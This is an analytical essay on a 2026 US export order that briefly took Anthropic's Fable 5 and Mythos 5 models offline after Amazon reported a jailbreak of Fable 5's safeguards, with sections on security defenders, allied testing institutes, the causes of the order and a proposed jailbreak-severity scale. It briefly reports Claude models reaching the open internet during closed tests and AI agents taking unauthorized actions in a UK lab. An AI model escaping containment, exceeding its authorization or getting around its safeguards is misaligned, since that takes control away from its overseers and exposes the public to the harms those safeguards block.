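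If they are right, the order did almost nothing to keep what Amazon had found from the intelligence services that worried Lutnick. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, and American export law could not stop Chinese officers from using it. The order may still have protected against a worse flaw that nobody had reported, since a determined attacker might have got further than Amazon did, but that benefit would have lasted 18 days. Anthropic also runs Fable 5 on servers it controls, so it can watch for abuse and cut off an attacker. Waiting a few days for better evidence is therefore less dangerous than it would be if someone had stolen the weights, because Anthropic could then do neither.

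### Defenders who lost the models

People who protect computer systems use the same skills as people who attack them, because both have to find the flaws first. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given selected organizations its Mythos models so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers learned to find them. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a blog post by the software company Box, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla repaired 271 in a single release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as the previous model had caught. The program had grown to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries around the time of the order.

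The order took Mythos 5 away from all of them. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired as a result. The loss may have been modest, since organizations that had just received thousands of reports probably had enough repairs to fill the 18 days, and they could still use other models.

The open letter criticizing the order said that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that taking them away would hurt defenders. But defenders would lose a great deal only if the models were much better than the alternatives, which would also give officials more reason to worry about who used them. The two claims are easier to reconcile if they apply to different models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, while the bypass of Fable 5 exposed only ordinary abilities. A narrower order could have left Mythos 5 with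 its approved American partners and dealt with Fable 5 separately. Commerce came closer to this on June 26, when it let selected American organizations have Mythos 5 back.

The fix that ended the order also had a downside for defenders. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and acknowledged that it would also stop more harmless requests in routine coding. When the filter stops a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mercor, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on its software engineering benchmark after its return, about ten points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost roughly half its lead. Fable 5's score on office tasks barely changed.

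Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos and would have to work with the restricted model. She had seen export controls cause a similar problem. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dozens of countries use to coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The wording was broad enough to cover specialists who warned one another about flaws or helped the victims of an attack, and Moussouris was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. Government experts had written that rule through a regular international process, so haste alone does not explain its crude wording.

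### Allies and safety institutes

Foreign defenders regained access later than Americans, and some did not have it to begin with. The European Union had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, and the order ended that offer within days, according to Chatham House. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

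Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September. The order explains at most part of the delay, because Commerce had lifted it about ten weeks earlier. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have the model, so Washington may have slowed access even after it stopped requiring a license.

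Allied governments also test models for danger, and losing access makes them less able to warn others. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the first Mythos model and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step network attack, which no model had done before. Chatham House argues that shutting out such institutes weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared emergency. A University of Surrey paper advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

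Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organizations received it, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not received before release. British officials saw a protectionist trend among American companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding the model a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

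Anthropic gave no reason for the September decision, and nothing public ties it to the June order. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before. In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, so the September decision looks more like an exception than a lasting policy.

### The incentive to disclose

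A control can also weaken security by making people less willing to report danger. If officials may respond to a report with a ban, a developer that finds a flaw in its own model could decide to repair it quietly, or avoid tests that might reveal more. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban would cost the company $230 million and that reporting the flaw carries a 2% chance of one. The expected cost of reporting is then $4.6 million. Suppose also that if the company stays silent and an outsider reports the flaw, the chance of a ban is 50%, because officials would think the company hid it. Silence then has a lower expected cost than reporting only if the chance of an outsider finding and reporting the flaw is below 4%.

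A company's incentive to report a flaw therefore depends on how much more harshly officials treat companies that hide flaws than those that admit them. In June the warning came from Amazon, not Anthropic, and officials said Anthropic's response provoked them. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A company that believes this has reason to report flaws early and cooperate, but one that believes Anthropic's account, in which officials gave it 90 minutes and no details, has less reason to trust them.

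Outsiders who find flaws face a different incentive. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so its warning led to its own customers losing two models. Moussouris gave a technical opinion that contradicted the government's, and the administration called her a "radical Democrat," according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She had helped the Pentagon set up its program that rewards people for reporting flaws. Other experts may hesitate to review a disputed report, though none has said publicly that this episode discouraged them.

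Security specialists also feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid attention. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who organized the open letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive research with American models. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, warned that developers might delay releases or even internal use because nobody had told them what was allowed. Anthropic's stricter filter fits the prediction that developers would remove useful abilities. Moussouris believes every American developer is now under pressure to copy it, but she does not name one that has.

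Some evidence suggests that companies did not generally retreat into secrecy. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to submit possible bypasses and announced a team to monitor reports around the clock. It also promised to tell the government about significant bypasses and share its fixes for testing. In September, three months after an export order, it voluntarily published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests meant to be closed, which suggests that the order had not frightened it into silence. The British institute had also reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorized actions in its laboratory.

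A few days after Trump's executive order of June 2, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models. Commerce's order to Anthropic can't have caused this secrecy, because it came later.

These public examples can't settle the matter, because no count includes the flaws that companies have kept to themselves. But they suggest that Anthropic now tells the US government more. It has promised American agencies earlier access to its models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Kessler hoped for something like this from the whole industry, telling the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Private reports to officials can get a flaw repaired, but they don't help a hospital or a foreign government decide whether to trust a model. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter essay,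 compares this with an older argument over whether researchers should publish software flaws. Keeping flaws secret had its own risks, partly because it left everyone dependent on a few large companies.

Defenders of the order could argue that it made Anthropic repair a flaw sooner. On June 12 the company was calling the finding minor, and by June 30 it had a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Other developers saw what happened when Anthropic argued, and the next one to receive such a warning will probably start work immediately. But nobody knows how long Anthropic would have taken without the order. The company also still maintained that the technique allowed only routine defensive work, so the faster repair may have fixed a flaw that mattered little. Faster repairs improve security most when officials and developers agree on which flaws are serious, and in June they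 disagreed.

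## How the advocacy was received and whether it caused the order

After June 12, 2026, many commentators said that Anthropic had only itself to blame, but for different reasons. Some thought its warnings about its own products had persuaded the government to issue the order. Others thought it had provoked the order that Friday by refusing to withdraw Fable 5. The first claim is about months of advocacy and the second is about a few phone calls, so a critic could be right about one and wrong about the other.

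### Critics who blamed Anthropic

According to Digital Today, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, dismissed Amodei's arguments about risk as fearmongering and thought Amodei was getting what he deserved. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, a newsletter essay published two days after the order, argued that the company "directly asked for this to happen" and quoted Amodei's sentence about a power to block models. In that sentence, Amodei made the power depend on an outside assessment, and in the next he limited it to four named risks. The quotation shows that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a model, which the company never denied, but the order met neither condition.

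Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, gave the fullest version of this argument in July in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026). He accused Anthropic of begging for government intervention to serve its own interests, and criticized it for complaining about controls on its models after lobbying for controls on Nvidia's chips. Yet he also called the decision to halt the models "inexplicable", which is odd if Anthropic's advocacy explains it. His best evidence is an administration official's remark to Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it.

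David Sacks made both charges at different times. Before the order, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But his June 13 post blamed Amodei's refusal to fix or withdraw the model and did not cite Anthropic's lobbying. Nolan reports that he described the government as acting reluctantly and hoping to see Fable 5 back soon. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official likewise blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the flaw. By August, Sacks was criticizing the lobbying again, mocking Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

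### Critics of both the lobbying and the order

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, two think tanks that favor light regulation, disliked Anthropic's lobbying but disliked the June order more. In Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, they wrote that no firm had done more than Anthropic to "whip up a panic" about frontier models. They had earlier opposed an "FDA for AI", a licensing scheme that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested before the administration walked it back. They considered the June order worse than red tape and compared it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without giving a reason.

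Thierer and Chilson expected companies to delay new models for fear of the same treatment. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) repeats their complaint that the government had hung "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". Thierer and Chilson also suspected that Anthropic might count the order as a partial win, since it set a precedent for blocking a model and let the company offer its own licensing plan as the sensible replacement. They may be right that Anthropic could use the order this way, but that would not show that the company wanted or caused it.

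The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, was equally critical of both sides. It accused Anthropic of feeding public anxiety by first calling Mythos too dangerous to release, and officials of feeding the hype instead of dispelling it. EFF thought Mythos was at most a modest advance and that controls on software threaten free speech, as they did in the 1990s. It had also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, so it was already committed to the view that the administration was punishing the company.

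### Calls for a law

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted the government to have the power to block models, objected to how officials had used it. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the government must be able to stop a model in extraordinary situations, but that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism" (MacKenzie, in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model*). Amodei had written something similar two days before the order. Anthropic objected to the standard that officials had applied. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company said that applying it to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

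Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, drew a similar lesson in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He expects "ad hoc legal contortions" until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. He thought the episode had settled that the government, not the companies, would decide when a model is too dangerous. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the *Financial Times* that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the purpose. The Irish Times also ran the report, under the title *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

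### Executives who had wanted no rules

Some of the complaints came from an industry that had backed the opposite policy. In May, technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to postpone even a voluntary review of new models. Fortune (2026) reported that one worry was that a later administration could easily make the review mandatory. Five weeks later, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives at frontier AI companies were telling Politico that the government's improvised approach did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. The executives who wanted rules in June may not be the donors who opposed them in May, so the shift may reflect different people speaking as much as a change of mind.

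Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, saw a "real need for a formal process" in place of one-off licenses. But companies were wary of pressing the White House for one. An adviser to several laboratories said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which cites Politico's reporting. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the new system "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials for dismissing the risks and therefore never hiring the experts they now needed.

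Investors worried about how long the policy would last. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that if the order was more than brief, it was bad news for anyone "assuming breakneck speed of AI adoption", Axios reported. The research firm Gartner warned its clients that this was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and that it would probably not be the last.

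### What the public thought

Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 American adults in the second half of June, while Fable 5 was offline. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that about 80% wanted the government to have authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. Almost nine in ten wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models. These two measures are the main elements of Anthropic's proposal. But only 9% thought the industry's ideas for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, and 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

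Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 30% of respondents trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough to say. The government's lead of about two to one therefore holds only among the 44% who chose a side, and the question did not measure whether people thought the order was a good idea.

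By contrast, in a February 25 poll of 1,976 adults during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 47% called penalizing the company government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In February the government wanted to use a model in ways its maker thought dangerous, and in June it wanted to stop a model its maker thought safe. Many people may have favored the more cautious side each time.

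### The Financial Times count

To examine the complaint that Anthropic talks too much about danger, the *Financial Times* counted terms related to risk, regulation and safety in what Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. The count covered official statements, social media posts and contributed articles, including those by Amodei and by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Digital Today, Anthropic averaged 5 such terms per 1,000 words, about eight times OpenAI's 0.6.

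| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 | 13 to 1 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 | 4 to 1 |

Anthropic used these three words 585 times and OpenAI used them 73 times. If the averages cover all the counted words together, the samples would contain about 117,000 words from Anthropic and 122,000 from OpenAI, and more if the newspaper also counted other terms. The samples are therefore large, and a few unusual posts can't explain a gap this wide.

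The count supports the claim that Anthropic wrote about danger much more often than OpenAI did, but it is a poor guide to what Anthropic was asking for. A sentence saying a model's risk is low raises the total as much as a warning does. "Vulnerability" is also the ordinary word for a software flaw, and Anthropic had spent the spring announcing how many of them Mythos had found. Altman saw that as salesmanship, and in April he joked that Anthropic's marketing amounted to telling people it had built a bomb and was about to drop it on them.

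Counting the words in the industry's advocacy does not show who read them. Linking the advocacy to the order would require evidence that officials relied on it, or that they treated companies differently depending on how forcefully each had warned.

### Six explanations of the order

Froman lists three causes that people in Washington and Silicon Valley were proposing (the jailbreak, the Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's dealings with a Korean telecommunications company) and says we may never know which was decisive. Anthropic's advocacy adds two more possible causes, the company's earlier statements about Mythos and Amodei's separate essay of June 10. The last is Anthropic's conduct on June 12. Each would lead us to expect something different about the order's timing, its target and how it could be resolved.

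| Explanation | When officials would act | Whom they would restrict | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | After June 10 | Any developer of a dangerous model | Independent testing |
| Anthropic's statements about Mythos | From April onward | The companies that warn most | Reassurance from the company |
| Amazon's report | After June 11 | Any model with the same flaw | A repair |
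| Foreign access to Mythos | On learning of the access | Foreign customers | Stricter checks on customers |
| The Pentagon dispute | At the first good opportunity | Anthropic alone | Concessions to the Pentagon |
| Refusal to withdraw Fable 5 | After the calls of June 12 | Companies that refuse | Cooperation |

The timing makes the essay an unlikely cause of the order. By the White House's account, officials first threatened export controls before the essay appeared. Hassett had already proposed licensing, and The Week's *AI* describes the White House considering "a formal government review process" before Trump signed his voluntary scheme. Others were also asking for controls. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that shortly before the order, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged officials to consider how to protect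 model weights from theft by China. If Amodei had published nothing that week, Amazon would still have called, and the order would probably still have come on Friday.

Anthropic's earlier statements about Mythos are a more likely cause of the order. In April the company limited the model's release, saying the security risks were too great. Lee (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the announcement alarmed businesses and governments. Skeptics wondered whether Anthropic lacked the computers to serve more customers. Whatever the reason for the limit, Mythos "spooked the national security apparatus", as *The Week* put it, and that fear led to much of what followed.

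But officials could be frightened by what Mythos did as well as by what Anthropic said about it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested its hacking ability in April, and the National Security Agency could do the same. If Anthropic had released Mythos without comment, governments would still have learned what it could do, perhaps later and after some damage. So Anthropic's statements probably alarmed officials sooner and more strongly. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* similarly accepts that Anthropic's talk may have invited the crackdown, but describes the order mainly as a move to bring a powerful technology under state control.

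### Amazon, the Korean customer and the calls

Amazon's report explains the timing of the order. People close to the matter told the *Financial Times* that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, and officials moved against it only after Amazon called. A US official said that patching the jailbreak could end the standoff. But the report doesn't explain why officials acted only against Anthropic, which told them that other companies' models could do the same. This didn't persuade them, Fortune (2026) reported, because they believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Amazon's finding seems to have mattered so much because the model behind the safeguards was Mythos.

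The Korean customer was SK Telecom, which had received Mythos through Anthropic's program for defenders. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, citing WIRED, reports that SK Telecom denied links to China, though its parent group does a lot of business there and held a stake in a state-owned Chinese carrier until 2009. The dispute over these ties gave officials the idea of using export law, and it fits an order written in terms of foreigners.

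It fits less well with what officials wanted the order to do. After reading the letter, Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick back and said that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). An official worried only about Korean or Chinese customers would have had no reason to want Americans cut off as well. The remark suggests that the nationality rule was a way to get a shutdown.

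Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model explains why the government sent a letter at all. Many of the same officials had been involved in the SK Telecom affair only weeks earlier, when officials told Anthropic to cut off the customer. Anthropic did so at once, and no order followed. In June, officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, Amodei argued with them, and the order came the same day. The June demand was much larger, since recalling a flagship product costs far more than losing one customer. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix the problem, but a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first answer to the Amazon report was "this is not a real issue".

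### The Pentagon dispute

The argument that the order was retaliation starts with a contract dispute in February. Anthropic was then the only AI developer whose models the military could use on its classified systems. According to the law firm Cravath's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), the company wanted contract terms that ruled out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons of the current generation. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials had previously used that label for companies they suspected of working with Russia or China.

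Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation. The judge wrote that the government may not commit "corporate murder" against a company for refusing to do what it wants, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). The magazine found it suspicious that the government discovered a threat in Anthropic's newest model just after failing to punish the company. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion on June 13, when he recalled that his department had thrown the company out and added, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness about national security.

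Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but not that he was involved. Amazon's warning went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom a source quoted in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called "the more reasonable actor" of the two. Bessent had helped repair relations with Anthropic after the February dispute. Officials and executives said that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's best models. If the administration had been looking for a pretext, the simplest course would have been to object to Fable 5 before June 9, while Anthropic was telling officials about the release.

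The February dispute probably hurt Anthropic by leaving it with little goodwill. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," an administration official told Axios, and those people now felt betrayed. A company with a better history might have won another weekend to argue its case. But Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, and no outsider knows how much the president's own dislike of the company mattered.

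### The comparison with GPT-5.6

Officials also restricted OpenAI's next model, which is some evidence that neither Anthropic's advocacy alone nor a grudge against Anthropic alone explains the order. On June 13 an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. On June 26 OpenAI announced that the administration would decide who got GPT-5.6 first. OpenAI had mentioned risk about an eighth as often as Anthropic, had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, and had not just published an essay asking for binding rules.

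The restrictions differed in form. Decker calls the limits on GPT-5.6 export controls, but PYMNTS describes pressure on OpenAI to confine the release to administration-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, held daily technical talks and announced a wide release by July 10, about two weeks later. Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The model's abilities therefore seem to have decided whether officials stepped in, while the company's cooperation affected how they did so.

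| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Already on sale or with partners | Before wide release |
| Company's response | Disputed the danger | Accepted a limited release |
| Instrument | Export order with threatened penalties | Informal request |
| Time restricted | From June 12 to July 1 | About two weeks |

The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI had watched what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation was partly a result of the June order. Delaying a product is also easier than recalling one. And after the criticism of the order, officials had a reason to treat the next company the same way, if only to show that they were not singling out Anthropic. Two cases are too few to separate these effects. Still, the GPT-5.6 case counts heavily against the view that a quieter company would have escaped restrictions altogether.

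These motives don't fully explain why the order was so blunt. One source told Axios that officials might have avoided export controls if government and industry had already agreed on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Biden's executive order had required companies to report whether people could trick their models into bypassing safeguards, but Trump had scrapped that requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would do much of the testing, had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center's tasks under Trump's AI plan would cost $84 million a year. Anthropic's advocacy had favored more testing, so the government's mistake on this matter was giving that advocacy too little weight.

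### Warnings without an incident

Events in September suggest that warnings from AI companies were not enough on their own to bring controls. Amodei published another essay and other technology leaders issued increasingly urgent warnings, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, thought federal rules almost unimaginable that year. According to Shalev (2026), in *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and mocked Amodei by name.

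Comparing June with September suggests that the incident did more than the advocacy to cause the order. In June, officials had a named product, a report from a company they trusted, and a flaw they could demand be fixed. In September, they had a general argument for legislation, which the president had publicly rejected. By late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) said lawmakers and the White House saw AI's outspoken leaders as a political liability. Officials had become more willing to tell AI executives to be quiet than to give them the rules they asked for.

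## How the controls were withdrawn and what companies asked for next

The limit on exported encryption that software publishers accepted in July 1992 did not fully disappear until January 2000. The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic after 18 days. Officials withdrew both controls without Congress or a court forcing them to, although an appeals court had come close to doing so on encryption.

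### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license, and officials told him Snuffle was a munition. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. After the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, she found the new licensing rules unconstitutional too.

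The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak.

American courts accept prior restraints only with the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The restraint can last only for a short, specified time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case. The encryption rules met none of these requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not ask a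 judge to review the decision.

The ruling never became a binding precedent. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed its rules before that hearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code, but that he needed a license to post the same code online. A district judge sided with the government in 1998 because he thought source code was mainly a working device. The Sixth Circuit reversed him in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government could still restrict the code, but it would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would directly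 reduce that harm. The judges sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

### The rules of January 2000

The White House announced the change on September 16, 1999, and Commerce published the regulations on January 14, 2000. After one technical review, a company could sell a retail encryption product with a key of any length to almost any buyer abroad, including foreign governments. Sales to the seven countries listed as sponsors of terrorism remained banned. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without a review, as long as they sent Commerce a copy or the web address. Foreigners working for American companies in the United States no longer needed a license to work on encryption.

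Some controls remained. Companies still had to submit products for review, report many of their foreign sales, and get licenses to sell specialized products to foreign governments.

The court rulings explain only part of why the controls were withdrawn. Junger's victory came three months after the new rules, so it can't have caused them. Bernstein's came before them and closely fits the new freedom to post source code. But the Ninth Circuit left object code undecided, and that was what companies like Microsoft sold, so the ruling gave no company a right to export a 128-bit browser.

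For commercial products, competition and Congress probably mattered more. Foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products by 1999, and the civil liberties group that backed Bernstein had shown that it could break a 56-bit key in days. More than half the members of the House were sponsoring a new version of the SAFE bill. By acting first, the administration could write the conditions itself rather than risk losing control of them. It also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI center to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence. The center was some compensation to the police for losing a policy that no longer kept strong encryption from anyone determined to have it.

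### Trusted partners, then everyone

Commerce withdrew the June 2026 order in two steps. The first came on June 26, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. According to Mayer Brown, the letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again.

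For these organizations, Commerce had stopped testing for nationality and relied on the employer's trustworthiness. An Indian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, because officials knew who the power company was. This is a better proxy than nationality for the danger Lutnick had described, and Commerce could have used it on June 12, since Anthropic already restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. It would not have worked for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use. This may be why Mythos 5 came back first, though it had fewer safeguards.

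Commerce lifted the rest of the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with its stricter filter. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the same center was responsible for the assessment behind the order. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. But Anthropic was quoting the center's view in its own favor, and the government has published neither assessment.

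Besides early access and advance reports, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government testers, set up teams for research on shared government priorities, provide a significant amount of computing power for official tests, and help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. No published document made any of these promises a condition for lifting the order, so outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, persuaded Lutnick. He wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which suggests that the decision involved more than a filter.

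The company had other reasons to settle. Bove pointed out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that the government might switch off the company's models at will, could have obstructed its plans to sell shares.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

On June 12 there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. When the order ended, Anthropic proposed a system in which reviewers would score each jailbreak on four criteria, and said it was drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

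| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow target | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known |

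The proposal did not specify how to combine the scores, and adding them can rank a harmless trick as worse than a dangerous one. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A well-known trick that works immediately on every kind of request, but yields only what a search engine would, scores 0, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. A difficult, secret method that gives an expert real help with attacking one kind of power station might score 3, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 5. To avoid this misranking, reviewers would have to consider capability gain first and use the other criteria only when it was high.

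Amazon's finding would have scored low on capability gain because older models could reproduce it, but officials feared that a better attacker might use the same gap to reach the abilities of Mythos. The scale rates only the jailbreak already found, not what it might lead to. Using it could still have narrowed the argument on June 12, because officials would have had to say which of these worried them.

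Anthropic also did not say what score should trigger government action. It committed to start work on a fix immediately in the most severe cases, such as when attackers were already using a jailbreak to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. In effect, companies proposed to write the scale and decide most of the responses. Officials who distrusted Anthropic's judgment in June would have had little reason to trust a scale it had drafted. The scale would be more credible if CAISI did the scoring.

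### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government while the models were offline (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, June 24, 2026). It asked a federal court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it, but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access.

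Courts generally won't decide a dispute that has ended. They make an exception when the government's action is too short to finish litigating and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. An 18-day order plainly meets the first condition. A customer might struggle to meet the second, since it would have to show that officials were likely to cut off another model it used. Anthropic would have had a stronger claim, because officials had publicly said they might use the same tool again.

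Bernstein got his ruling because officials kept refusing him for years. Short-lived controls do less damage, but the government can repeat them without having to defend them in court. The novel legal claims Mayer Brown identified are therefore no weaker than they were on June 12. Those claims are that an AI model is itself controlled technology and that giving someone access to it is an export.

### Seven and a half years and 18 days

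The encryption limits lasted about 150 times as long as the June order, partly because officials had different aims in each case. Each month of weak encryption abroad helped the NSA, and no change a company made to its product would have made the agency stop wanting the delay. In June, officials had a complaint about one product, and Anthropic could change it.

The number of people who had to agree also differed. Before the encryption rules could be relaxed, the NSA, the FBI, the Commerce Department and the White House had to settle a dispute, and the government then had to publish regulations. Lutnick had imposed the June order without another agency's review, and he could end it with a letter. A small office can be slow too, since the White House science office took eighteen months to replace the DNA rules that Trump had ordered it to revise within 90 days.

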